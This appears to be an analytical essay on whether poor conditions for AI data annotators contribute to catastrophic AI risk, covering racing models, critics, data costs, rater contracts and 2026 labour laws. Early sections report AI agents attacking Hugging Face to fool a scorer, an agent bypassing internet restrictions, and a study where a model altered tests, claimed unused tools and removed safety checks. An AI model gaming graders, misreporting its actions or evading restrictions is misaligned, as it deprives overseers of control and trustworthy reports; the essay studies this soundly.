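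One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Agents that coordinate against a company's restrictions are much closer to a loss of human control than a chatbot biased toward long answers. If automated scoring causes incidents like this one, improving raters' conditions looks like the wrong remedy.

That conclusion goes slightly too far, because the faulty test explains what the agents were trying to achieve on that occasion but not why they were willing to attack another company to achieve it. That willingness presumably came from earlier training, and the investigation did not cover incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to find out which motives drive such behaviour and how training and deployment produce them. Until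 they do, nobody can say whether human feedback contributed, or how much.

The OpenAI paper on emergent misalignment suggests that flawed automated graders are a more likely source of risk than tired raters. Wang and colleagues studied a model that learned to cheat on programming problems because its automated grader didn't detect when it altered the tests. By the end of training it cheated about 80 per cent of the time. It gave no misaligned answers to the usual evaluation questions, but it was more likely than a model with a stricter grader to answer as though it had used tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

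This is the closest experimental link between poor supervision and the behaviour that makes people worry about catastrophe. The supervisor here was a program, but people design the tasks, write many of the tests and rubrics, and check whether the graders work. If they have too little time, they may leave loopholes that a model then learns to exploit. This possibility supports the quality version better than preference labels do. However, no published study appears to have measured whether these people's working conditions affect the number of loopholes.

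The table applies the same three tests to each route. "Shown" means an experiment has found the link, "plausible" means the evidence is indirect or the argument untested, and "missing" means there is no good evidence yet.

| Route | Worse conditions cause the error | The error changes the model | The change could lead to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding answers that only look right | Plausible: short deadlines limit checking, but unhurried raters also reward persuasive errors | Shown in small models | Plausible if developers rely on AI systems to judge safety |
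| Weak refusals and filters | Plausible: unclear instructions cause errors in other labelling tasks | Shown for labels from an AI grader | Plausible, but only if other safeguards also fail |
| Bad data on one subject that causes broad misbehaviour | Missing | Shown for deliberately bad data; missing for ordinary human mistakes | Plausible, but the experiments mostly measured answers to questions |
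| Loopholes in tasks, rubrics and automated graders | Missing | Shown: a weak grader led to cheating, deception and the removal of safety checks | Plausible: agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to fool a scorer |

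## Whether racing causes both poor conditions and catastrophic risk

The common-cause version of the inseparability objection holds that racing causes both poor working conditions and catastrophic risk. It could be true even if bad labels from tired raters never made a model more dangerous.

1. Competition between developers rewards speed and low cost.
2. That pressure worsens annotators' working conditions.
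3. The same pressure makes developers skimp on safety, which makes catastrophe more likely.

Therefore poor working conditions are evidence of catastrophic risk, or part of it, and AI safety can't leave them to others.

Most safety researchers accept premise 3, and so do many of their critics. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) count competitive pressure among the root causes that both the ethics and alignment camps want to address. Premise 2 and the step from the premises to the conclusion are more doubtful.

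### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal version of premise 3. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

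A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. A win is worth *s* to the team, because *s* is the chance that its AI works, so the cut raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × *s*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster one point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss as long as *s* is above 0.5, so both teams cut safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

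With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it loses only 0.002 from the same cut. The teams keep cutting until *s* is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. In general, teams in this situation choose *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

The results change if every team knows the others' capabilities. The leading team then needs only enough speed to keep the second team from catching up, so it sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it would accept a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster in both situations, calculated from the formulas with μ = 1.

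| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one project wins everything and that a team can trade safety for speed at a fixed rate, so these percentages aren't forecasts. Still, the model shows why sensible people might take risks that all of them would rather avoid.

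The model does not include annotators, but it can be extended to them. A racing team gives something up only if doing so makes it faster. Shorter deadlines for annotators do that directly, while low pay does so only if the developer is held back by a lack of money. A race should actually raise pay for anyone with scarce skills, because several developers want to hire them at once. Racing therefore explains rushed work better than it explains low pay.

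### What the critics say

Most writers who connect labour to the race make a broader argument. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, compares AI companies to colonial powers. She told The Intercept (2026) that empires grow rich by "exploiting extraordinary amounts of labor and not actually paying that labor sufficiently". She says they excuse this by claiming to be a good empire that has to beat an evil one. According to Hao, OpenAI once cast Google as the evil empire, and Silicon Valley now casts China in that role. In an interview with Long Lead, she explicitly linked this to annotators, saying that the supposedly good empire claims it needs to "do all this labor exploitation".

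In *Decolonizing the Future*, a podcast interview, Hendrix (2025) asked Hao what she held OpenAI responsible for. Hao said that OpenAI had turned the pursuit of human-level AI into a race of scale, and that the resulting escalation is "truly the thing that is bringing us towards catastrophe". She went on to describe that catastrophe as a world in which a few companies decide who has rights, privacy and economic opportunities. Someone could agree with her and still doubt that the race will lead to mass death or to machines nobody can control.

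Hao also recalled asking OpenAI about its Kenyan labellers for a Wall Street Journal article. By her account, the company replied that such work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity. This justification rests on high stakes rather than rivalry, so a company with no competitors could have given the same answer.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, puts more weight on size than on speed. Its *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that "many of the clearest pathologies within the AI industry are driven by scale". The examples it gives are climate damage, privacy and security failures, and concentrated markets, and they don't include annotators. Elsewhere the institute writes of a vision of "infinite scale no matter the cost" and says that in 2024 companies rushed inaccurate and insecure products to market.

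AI Now also accuses people who warn of existential risk of having "done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. Their warnings make AI sound immensely powerful, which encourages governments to treat its development as an arms race. If that is right, the safety field has helped cause the race, and so perhaps some of the harm to annotators. Its members would then have a duty to those annotators, even if helping them did not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

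Adio Dinika, of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), comes closest to saying that racing causes both poor conditions and catastrophic risk. He spoke to Varsha Bansal for her Guardian article about Google's raters, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). "Speed eclipses ethics," Dinika said. "The AI safety promise collapses the moment safety threatens profit." Bansal reports that, in his view, companies put safety first only until it slows their race for market dominance. He was generalising from cases he had seen, and he was discussing the safety of an ordinary chatbot.

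### A fork or a chain

Even if all three critics are right about the race, it doesn't follow that better conditions for annotators would make anyone safer. That depends on how racing, poor conditions and catastrophic risk are causally connected, and there are two simple possibilities.

Fork: poor conditions ← racing → neglected safety → catastrophe

Chain: racing → poor conditions → worse safety data → catastrophe

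Suppose a law doubled every annotator's pay and halved their workload. If racing raises catastrophic risk by worsening annotators' conditions and therefore the safety data (the chain), the law would improve the data and lower the risk. If racing causes poor conditions and catastrophic risk separately (the fork), the risk would stay the same, because developers would be just as keen to overtake each other and would still skimp on testing. The chain just adds racing to the start of the quality version of the objection, so it has the same gaps. The common-cause version therefore has to rely on the fork to add anything.

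If racing causes both poor conditions and catastrophic risk, poor conditions might still be a useful warning sign. Suppose half of all developers neglect safety, and that 80 per cent of those developers give their annotators poor conditions, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. An outsider who learns that a developer's annotators have poor conditions should then raise the estimated chance that it neglects safety from 50 to 67 per cent. That would help a regulator decide which developers to inspect.

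However, poor conditions are a useful sign of neglect only if careful developers are less likely to impose them. If 95 per cent of neglectful developers and 90 per cent of careful ones impose poor conditions on their annotators, finding such conditions raises the chance that a developer is neglectful only from 50 to 51 per cent. A sudden change might be more informative than long-standing conditions. If a supplier has always allowed 30 minutes for a task but cuts this to 15 just before a client's product launch, the client is probably in a hurry and may be rushing its safety tests too.

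Regulators would also weaken the sign by acting on it. If the law required 30 minutes per task, a developer could rush everything else without this showing up in its raters' task times. Fixing annotators' conditions therefore partly conflicts with using those conditions as evidence, though this isn't a reason to let annotators suffer to preserve the sign.

### Before and during the race

If racing worsens annotators' working conditions, those conditions should have deteriorated as competition grew. The Intercept dates the race's acceleration to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in 2022, which allows a rough comparison of conditions before and after.

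Pay hasn't clearly declined. Sama's workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling OpenAI's text in late 2021, and Grace earned about $1.35 before tax at the same firm in 2026. The jobs differed, but prices have risen since, so she was probably somewhat worse off. Pay seems to have risen for American raters working on Google's products. Appen's raters earned $10 an hour until a rise to $14.50 in 2023, and Bansal reports that GlobalLogic's start at $16 or $21, depending on their grade.

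Deadlines and job security fit the theory better. GlobalLogic began this work in 2023 with 25 "super raters", its more qualified grade, and increased their number to almost 2,000 as the race to improve chatbots intensified. Deadlines shortened during the expansion. Rolling layoffs followed in 2025, and workers told Bansal that only about 1,500 raters of both grades were left. On this one project, competition appears to have raised pay but shortened deadlines and reduced job security within about two years.

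Racing may have both worsened working conditions and loosened safety rules on the same project. Early in 2025, the raters noticed that answers that had once broken the safety rules were now acceptable. According to a GlobalLogic document, a model could repeat hate speech or violent material if the user had supplied it first. The raters saw tighter deadlines and looser safety rules within about a year of each other. But Google denied having changed its policy on hate speech. A company might also allow a chatbot to repeat a slur for reasons unrelated to haste, such as complaints from historians whose quotations the chatbot had refused to discuss.

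Ordinary outsourcing explains much of the rest. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Hao began finding companies that exploited workers in poorer countries. The Facebook moderators whom Williams and colleagues described already had only 50 seconds to judge a violent video, and that pressure did not come from a race to build superintelligence.

Labour law also affects working conditions. Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association told Arends that Big Tech obeys labour laws in countries that take them seriously, but that in Kenya "there's nothing to follow". Kings Korodi, who organises tech workers in Nairobi, said that the Kenyan government lags behind on protection because it wants to attract outsourcing investment. The introduction to Kinyua's interview in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) makes a similar complaint about politicians. If a company is in the same race everywhere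 but treats people better where the law requires it, differences in law explain the difference in treatment.

A defender could reply that racing puts pressure on working conditions and that weak law determines which workers are affected. This is plausible and would explain why American annotators have some of the same problems. The union CWA says the AI industry is driving a "race to the bottom" on conditions in rich and poor countries alike. But a single survey from 2025 can't show that conditions are getting worse, and a race to the bottom between suppliers isn't the same as a race between developers. Suppliers also undercut each other in industries such as clothing, where companies don't expect to gain great power by developing a product first.

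A broader reply is that social media companies were also competing, so competition still caused the bad conditions. On that view, the common cause is ordinary commercial competition, which an agreement to slow development of the most powerful AI systems would not remove. Annotators could still earn $1.35 an hour even if each model took a year longer to build.

### Whether safer developers treat annotators better

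Another test is to compare developers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and its red-teamers in 2022 could earn more than seven times as much as OpenAI's labellers in Nairobi. This doesn't show that Anthropic treated annotators better, because it recruited its red-teamers in the United States, where such a wage was ordinary. Today both companies buy data from Surge AI, and neither publishes enough about its annotators for anyone to compare their treatment.

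Even good data might not show whether racing is the cause. If every developer is in the same race, racing could worsen conditions everywhere without producing any difference between them. Researchers would learn more by following one company over time to see whether its raters get less time per task when a rival releases a better model.

Competition might sometimes help. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a very hostile blog post, Casilli cites TechCrunch in describing how Meta did a deal worth nearly $15 billion with Scale AI, found Scale's data below the promised standard and began using Mercor and Surge as well. A developer that badly wants to win has a reason to avoid suppliers whose rushed workers produce poor data. Yet Mercor moved its own workers from $21 an hour to $16 within months, so competition over quality doesn't guarantee that workers will benefit.

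Mergers between competitors are also awkward for the common-cause version, because they could make the race safer but annotators' jobs worse. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since in their model fewer teams usually means less danger. But a merger also removes a buyer of annotation, and suppliers that already get up to 48 per cent of their revenue from one client would have even less power to refuse its terms.

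### Data work and compute

Williams and colleagues make the bolder claim that companies would spread harmful technology more slowly if they couldn't exploit labour. If so, annotators' conditions would also affect the race itself, and fair pay would reduce catastrophic risk even if no label improved. Fair pay could slow the race by raising costs only if data work makes up a large part of what developers spend.

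In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing power used to train the leading models. They compared the combined revenues of large data companies, including about $870 million for Scale AI, with the training costs of models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

The comparison is lopsided because it sets the data companies' revenues from all customers against the computing cost of only each model's final training run. Zhu and Kang say they left out the cost of building data centres and the research that comes before training. Epoch AI, which estimates AI companies' spending, also distinguishes a final run from the experimental runs that prepare for it. A developer pays for all of these, so the cost of the final run is a poor measure of what it can afford.

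Compared with OpenAI's total budgets, however, its spending on data looks small. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, about nine times Scale AI's revenue from all its customers, and $19.18 billion in 2025. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million for data in one year and less in later years. That is about 6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 and under 2 per cent of its planned spending on training in 2026. Spending on training data can also include purchases that involve no annotators.

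Other estimates of data spending are higher. Manu Sharma, who runs the data company Labelbox, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory* that every leading Western lab spends more than $1 billion a year on data. He has an interest in making the market sound big. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue puts total spending on outside suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year, which is compatible with Sharma's claim.

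If OpenAI spent $1 billion on data and had to double that, taking the extra money from its $32 billion training budget, it would have $31 billion left for training. Since it planned to double its training budget in a year, it would get back to $32 billion in about two weeks. Raising pay for only the workers with the strongest claim to it would cost far less. OpenAI's 2021 contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, so paying ten times as much would have cost about $1.8 million more.

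Fair pay would raise costs proportionally more for a small developer. Zhu and Kang cite SkyRL-SQL, a specialised model whose training took $360 of computing power and 600 examples that they value at $60,000. Doubling the price of annotation would nearly double that project's cost, but would raise costs only slightly for the companies in the race.

Slower work could delay developers more than costlier work, but they can often avoid the delay by hiring more raters. If raters spend 30 minutes on a task instead of 15, a client in a hurry can ask for twice as many, and GlobalLogic's expansion suggests that raters aren't hard to find. Hiring more people works less well when the task needs specialists, since few people can judge whether a procedure for growing a virus would succeed.

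Annotators could also slow a project by refusing to work, because a developer may be unable to finish without them, however small their share of the budget. Workers have begun to organise. The newsletter AI for Social Impact reports that in January 2026 staff at Covalen in Dublin, whose work for Meta includes AI training, went on strike for union recognition and better wages. But strikers normally want better terms and go back to work once they get them, so the model still gets built. Strikes would slow the race for long only if slowing it were one of the strikers' demands.

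### What annotators could report

Better conditions might also lower risk by making annotators secure enough in their jobs to report dangers they would otherwise keep to themselves. Raters see faults before the public does. One of GlobalLogic's raters told Bansal that he and his colleagues weren't very surprised when Google's search summaries told a user to put glue on pizza in 2024, because they had seen plenty of "crazy stuff" from these models. He also said the company became very interested in quality after the public ridicule, but only briefly.

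In May 2023 a contract rater for Appen wrote to the US Congress that the pace of the work would make Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, "faulty" and "dangerous". Appen dismissed and later reinstated a group of raters. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called this part of a pattern of "very swift retaliation" against tech workers who organise for better pay or object to a product on ethical grounds. Her remark covers both motives, so it doesn't establish that Appen dismissed anyone for warning about safety.

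The clearest account of fear comes from Nairobi. In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet revealed that Meta's smart glasses captured intimate recordings. Grace told Arends that by midnight that day Meta had removed all the work from Sama's queues, and that a search for the leaker followed. Staff heard that whoever had talked would be dealt with. In April more than 1,000 of them lost their jobs, and Grace says they were told it was because of the exposé. Neither Meta nor Sama answered Arends's questions, so this is only one side of the story, but workers at other suppliers who heard it would be wary of talking to journalists.

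A small increase in each rater's willingness to report a fault could matter a great deal when many raters see it. If 1,000 raters notice the same fault and each independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance, it is 63 per cent. But raters who share an employer and hear the same rumours may all stay silent, so protecting the whole group is more valuable than relying on one brave person.

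The harder problem is that annotators often don't know what they are looking at, and confidentiality agreements stop them from comparing notes that might together reveal a problem. Signs of a catastrophic fault would also often be in places annotators never see, such as the records of an agent's actions or a decision to shorten a security review. A developer's own engineers are better placed to report these signs. Among annotators, secure jobs and legal protection would improve safety most if they went to the specialists who test models for dangerous abilities.

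The known warnings were about unreliable chatbots and private recordings, not catastrophes. They show that annotators notice things worth reporting and sometimes suffer for reporting them, which is a good reason to protect them. Whether a future warning could prevent something much worse is guesswork, but this route has an advantage over the one through quality because a single report might be enough.

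### The pauses and pledges of 2026

The best recent evidence on premise 3 comes from developers' conduct in 2026, and it is mixed. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the rule that Armstrong and colleagues derived for a team that knows its rivals' capabilities, in which the team's safety depends on the size of its lead.

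OpenAI, on the other hand, did slow down. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described a two-week pause in part of its training that summer, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). So competition doesn't always force a developer to keep going. But these pauses came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face or got round their restrictions. A company that has just learned how weak its precautions were has a selfish reason to improve them, even during a race.

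Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. One would expect this from people who would take more care if their rivals did too. But a leading company gives up little by saying this, and a slower race might suit whoever is ahead.

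Altogether, this is decent evidence that racing affects how developers treat safety, but it is no evidence about annotators, whose working conditions aren't among Amodei's three steps. If premise 2 were true, a slower race might give annotators longer deadlines and fewer projects that start and stop within days, but it could also leave them without work, since most have no guaranteed hours. When Meta emptied the queues in Nairobi, the pressure of work vanished overnight, and the workers lost their jobs soon afterwards. For someone paid by the task, a two-week pause in training may mean two weeks without pay, unless her contract requires the client to pay her during the pause.

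## Whether better conditions are a good use of safety resources

Suppose one of the doubtful links holds. For example, suppose a 15-minute deadline makes raters miss errors they would have caught in 30 minutes, and some of those errors make a model more dangerous. People may then draw three conclusions at once, each of which needs different evidence: that developers should treat annotators better, that safety researchers should study working conditions, and that safety funders should pay for labour reform.

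The claim that developers should treat annotators better depends on evidence that working conditions harm people and that developers can change them, not on whether those conditions affect alignment quality or catastrophic risk. There is reasonable evidence of both, since some people who work with disturbing material develop lasting symptoms, and clients can cut the time allowed per task or cancel a project overnight.

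To justify studying whether working conditions affect safety, researchers need a plausible effect, an affordable test and somebody who would act on the result, but not prior proof of the effect. A trial of deadlines would test a plausible effect at an affordable price, with judgements costing about $9,000 for each feature tested. But it would do little for safety if every supplier ignored the result.

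Labour reform needs the most evidence, because a funder has to believe that reform would improve conditions, that better conditions would improve labels, that better labels would make a catastrophe less likely, and that no other grant would do more. The reform also has to change the condition that causes the errors. A higher minimum wage doesn't lengthen a 15-minute deadline, and a supplier might shorten the deadline to recover the cost.

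### One sum spent four ways

The best way for developers to improve their labels depends on what kind of errors raters make. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers and pays one rater $1 to label each pair. A fifth of the labels are wrong, and the developer has another $20,000 to spend.

It could raise the fee to $3 a label. Suppose this reduces raters' random slips by a tenth, roughly what the bonus achieved in the wheelchair-access experiment. It could test and rewrite its instructions, which might halve the errors that raters share because the instructions mislead them, but wouldn't prevent slips. It could have two more raters label each pair and accept the majority's choice. Or it could pay for filtering, in which software flags labels that don't fit the overall pattern and experts correct them. Suppose filtering removes two-fifths of the slips. It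 removes none of the shared errors, because they are part of the pattern.

The table shows what percentage of labels would still be wrong.

| Use of the $20,000 | All errors are random slips | Half are slips, half are shared | All errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| Clearer instructions | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Two more raters per pair | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| Filtering | 12% | 16% | 20% |

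If three raters each mislabel a fifth of the pairs independently, their majority vote will be wrong on about 10 per cent. If all three follow the same misleading guideline, they will be wrong on the same pairs and the vote will not correct them. With these numbers, clearer instructions help more than extra raters once shared errors make up a little over three-fifths of the total. That threshold is lower if shared errors do more damage than independent ones, which is likely because independent errors partly cancel out in training. If a shared error does twice as much harm as an independent one, clearer instructions are already the better choice when half of the errors are shared.

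Instructions also cost less per pair as a dataset grows. The $20,000 comes to $2 a pair for 10,000 pairs and 2 cents a pair for a million, whereas the cost of extra raters per pair stays the same.

Higher pay does badly here partly because the example assumes that raters work at the same speed for more money. The developer could instead keep the hourly rate and use the $3 to give raters three times as long. If haste caused half of the shared errors and the extra time removed that half, this would work as well as rewriting the instructions.

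A developer can estimate which column it is in before it spends the money by having two raters label the same pairs. If each rater mislabels a fifth of the pairs, they will agree on 68 per cent of them when all their errors are independent slips and on every pair when all their errors are shared. Perfect agreement could also mean that the labels are all correct, so the developer needs some pairs with known answers to distinguish shared errors from correct labels.

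### What a safety funder would get

A charity has little reason to pay for any of these options. A company that spends billions of dollars on training can afford to rewrite its own guidelines, and a grant might only save it the money. The charity could do more by paying for research companies haven't done, or reforms they would resist.

Nobody has good evidence for the values needed to estimate the benefit of reform, but an example shows how much the result depends on them. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 10 per cent chance of improving conditions for 20 per cent of the annotators who produce safety data, and that better conditions would prevent 10 per cent of those annotators' errors. Suppose also that annotators' errors account for 1 per cent of all catastrophic risk, and that the risk from them falls in proportion to their number. The campaign would then lower catastrophic risk by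 an expected 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one part in 50,000. If annotators' errors accounted for 10 per cent of the risk, the reduction would be one part in 5,000, and if they accounted for none, it would be zero.

The same campaign could still be an excellent labour project. If success would raise the incomes of 10,000 annotators by $1,000 a year each, a 10 per cent chance of success is worth $1 million a year to them in expectation. The campaign would pay for itself in a year even if it prevented no bad labels. A funder that cares about workers' incomes could support it on those grounds, but one that has promised its donors to reduce catastrophic risk needs to judge the campaign by its effect on that risk.

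### Monitoring and payment by results

A developer that wants better labels can also watch its raters more closely and pay them by results. Suppliers commonly compare raters' labels with an expert's, and some hide test questions with known answers among the real tasks. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that expert checks work poorly for preference labels, because careful people can reasonably prefer different answers. It proposes checking whether each rater is self-consistent, which a supplier can do by showing a rater the same pair of answers twice.

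In their model, a rater either considers a pair carefully or picks an answer at random. A hypothetical example shows why checking whether raters repeat their own choices can reveal more than comparing them with an expert. Suppose one rater considers 90 per cent of pairs carefully and another 60 per cent. When they are careful, both agree with the expert 70 per cent of the time and always repeat their own choices. The careful rater will then agree with the expert on 68 per cent of all pairs and the careless one on 62 per cent, a difference that is hard to detect. But the careful rater will repeat her own choice about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the careless one. To tell them apart with about a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either for the other, a supplier would need roughly 680 comparisons with the expert but only about 30 repeats.

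Liu and colleagues then ask how a company should use such checks to set pay, given that careful work takes the rater more effort and the company can't directly see how careful she was. They compare two contracts. A binary contract has two levels of pay, such as a basic fee with a bonus for passing a threshold. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the rater's average score.

For each contract, they calculate how far the company falls short of what it could achieve by observing quality perfectly. With *n* checks, each providing an amount of information *I*, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*In* log *n*) for the binary contract and 1/(*In*) for the linear one. Going from 10 checks to 1,000 cuts the shortfall to roughly a seventeenth under the binary contract and a hundredth under the linear one. They also prove that no other kind of contract improves faster than the linear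 one as the number of checks grows.

This is useful for a company whose raters are careless, but it deals only with random error. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so repeats won't reveal her bias and a linear contract will pay her in full. Raters who all consult the same chatbot could also score well on consistency. Dias found that Brazilian workers checking facts for Meta through Appen were paid about 10 US cents a post, with a target of 40 posts an hour. Under pressure to finish each post in 90 seconds, including some about politics or the floods in Brazil, they often asked ChatGPT.

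The model also assumes that raters choose how careful to be. Liu and colleagues themselves mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of poor labels. Payment by results fixes neither, and a rater whose deadline is too short loses pay because of somebody else's decision.

### When better labels mean worse jobs

The quality version of the inseparability objection raises a moral difficulty. If the reason to treat annotators well is that they will produce better labels, the same reason supports anything else that improves labels, including surveillance, hidden tests and quick dismissal.

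Suppose a supplier gives each rater 30 repeated pairs a month and dismisses anyone who matches their earlier choice on fewer than 24. With the numbers above, the rule catches about 89 per cent of the careless raters in the first month. It also dismisses about 2 per cent of the careful ones by chance. If the supplier applies the rule every month, more than a fifth of the careful raters will lose their jobs within a year. The supplier's labels may still improve if it can replace these raters easily.

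Hidden tests can also be unfair, because an annotator given vague instructions can fail a test that relies on a definition she never saw. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 94 per cent of crowdworkers had lost pay for some of their work or had it rejected. It adds that unclear instructions often cause rejections, and that some platforms let clients keep work they have refused to pay for. On those platforms, a client whose instructions were unclear can blame the worker, withhold payment and still use the label.

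Harsh treatment may often backfire eventually, as good raters leave and the rest learn to satisfy the test instead of doing the task. But if label quality is the only reason to treat raters decently, the case for decent treatment depends on experimental results. If a trial showed that frightened raters were slightly more accurate, anyone relying on that reason alone would have to recommend frightening them.

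A better reply is that annotators' claims don't depend on whether meeting them makes AI safer. A labeller who still has nightmares about text she read in 2021 can't improve those labels now, and the model trained on them may no longer be in use, so counselling her would not improve any future system. A developer that caused her injury still owes her help, just as a mine owner owes compensation to a miner who can no longer dig.

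As AI feedback takes over routine comparisons, the quality argument for treating human raters well weakens, and it disappears once a developer stops using them. Automation does not remove their claims to unpaid wages or treatment. Advocates who tell companies that fair treatment pays for itself may win improvements sooner, but they give companies an excuse to withdraw those improvements when fair treatment is no longer profitable.

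The quality argument is still useful. A developer can first decide what it owes annotators, then choose the most effective method that meets those obligations. Hidden tests could be acceptable if the supplier told annotators that tests existed, paid them for the time, let them appeal the results, and checked its instructions whenever many people failed the same question. Dismissing annotators at random would not be acceptable, however much it improved the labels.

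### Records, limits and audits

Some measures would help annotators and also show whether conditions affect labels. The simplest is to record working conditions with each dataset. CrowdWorkSheets, by Díaz and colleagues, is a framework for documenting how a dataset's makers defined the task, chose the annotators and platform, checked the results and maintained the data after release. They treat low pay and the client's power over workers as obstacles to both well-being and good work. For example, they observe that workers who find a task ambiguous tend to guess what the client wants.

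For preference labels, a useful record would include the time allowed and the time taken, the version of the instructions, how long the rater had been working, and how much disturbing material she had seen that day. Researchers could then check whether choices change late in a shift or after an hour of reading about abuse. The record should also give hourly pay, with unpaid time counted. In one study that Díaz and colleagues cite, counting unpaid work lowered the median wage on Mechanical Turk from $3.76 an hour to $2.83. Documentation that gave only the higher figure would mislead anyone trying to relate pay to quality.

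Such records can become another way to watch workers. A supplier could use them to dismiss anyone who slows down after seeing something upsetting. It would be safer to remove names before researchers see the records and to bar managers from using them to assess individuals.

Limits on exposure to disturbing text are easier to justify as protection than as a way to improve labels, and even the protection depends on how harm builds up. If 30 annotators each read such text for eight hours a day and their employer caps this at two, it needs 120 people to do the same work. The cap reduces total harm if long exposure is disproportionately harmful, but if every hour carries the same risk, it spreads the same harm over four times as many people. A developer can reduce harm in either case by also cutting the total hours of exposure, for example by having software sort the obvious cases so that people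 read only the doubtful ones. Annotators also need other paid work for the remaining six hours, or they will lose income.

Audits could help improve both working conditions and data quality if they assessed both. Fairwork assesses pay, contracts and management, so a client can learn from its scores that a supplier underpays people, but not how many errors a shorter deadline causes. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large developers, asks companies in its voluntary guidelines to pay data workers at least a local living wage and to try out a task before launching it. Trying out a task helps workers by showing how long it takes, and helps the developer by revealing confusing instructions early. An auditor could also run the proposed trial of deadlines on a sample of tasks.

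### What the new laws require

Two recent laws would require some of these measures, at least formally. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted a treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that delegates approved it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, and that it covers online work such as data labelling and content moderation. The United States, where many leading developers are based, voted against it.

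The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments to make platforms tell workers about automated systems that monitor them. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their access to work, and for a review if a platform closes their account or withholds their pay. But the minimum wage is compulsory only for workers in an employment relationship, and governments only have to "give consideration" to one for the self-employed.

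The treaty takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, and then binds only countries that have ratified. In September 2026 unions were still pressing the government of Mauritius to ratify it, according to *Mauritius*, a notice from BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* notes that the treaty formally applies to platforms, so workers at conventional firms may get weaker safeguards even if similar software controls them. This could include annotators employed by outsourcing firms such as Sama.

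The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is more detailed. It presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls her work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Only a human may decide to close her account, and the platform must give her written reasons and respond to a request for review within two weeks. These rules would make it harder for a supplier to dismiss raters automatically for a low consistency score.

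The directive also requires platforms to assess psychosocial risks from their automated systems and forbids them from using those systems to put "undue pressure" on platform workers. This is the closest either law comes to regulating deadlines, and neither sets a minimum time per task. A campaign for ratification would therefore be less useful to a safety funder who thinks haste causes dangerous errors than to one who blames low pay, although the evidence that pay has an effect is weak.

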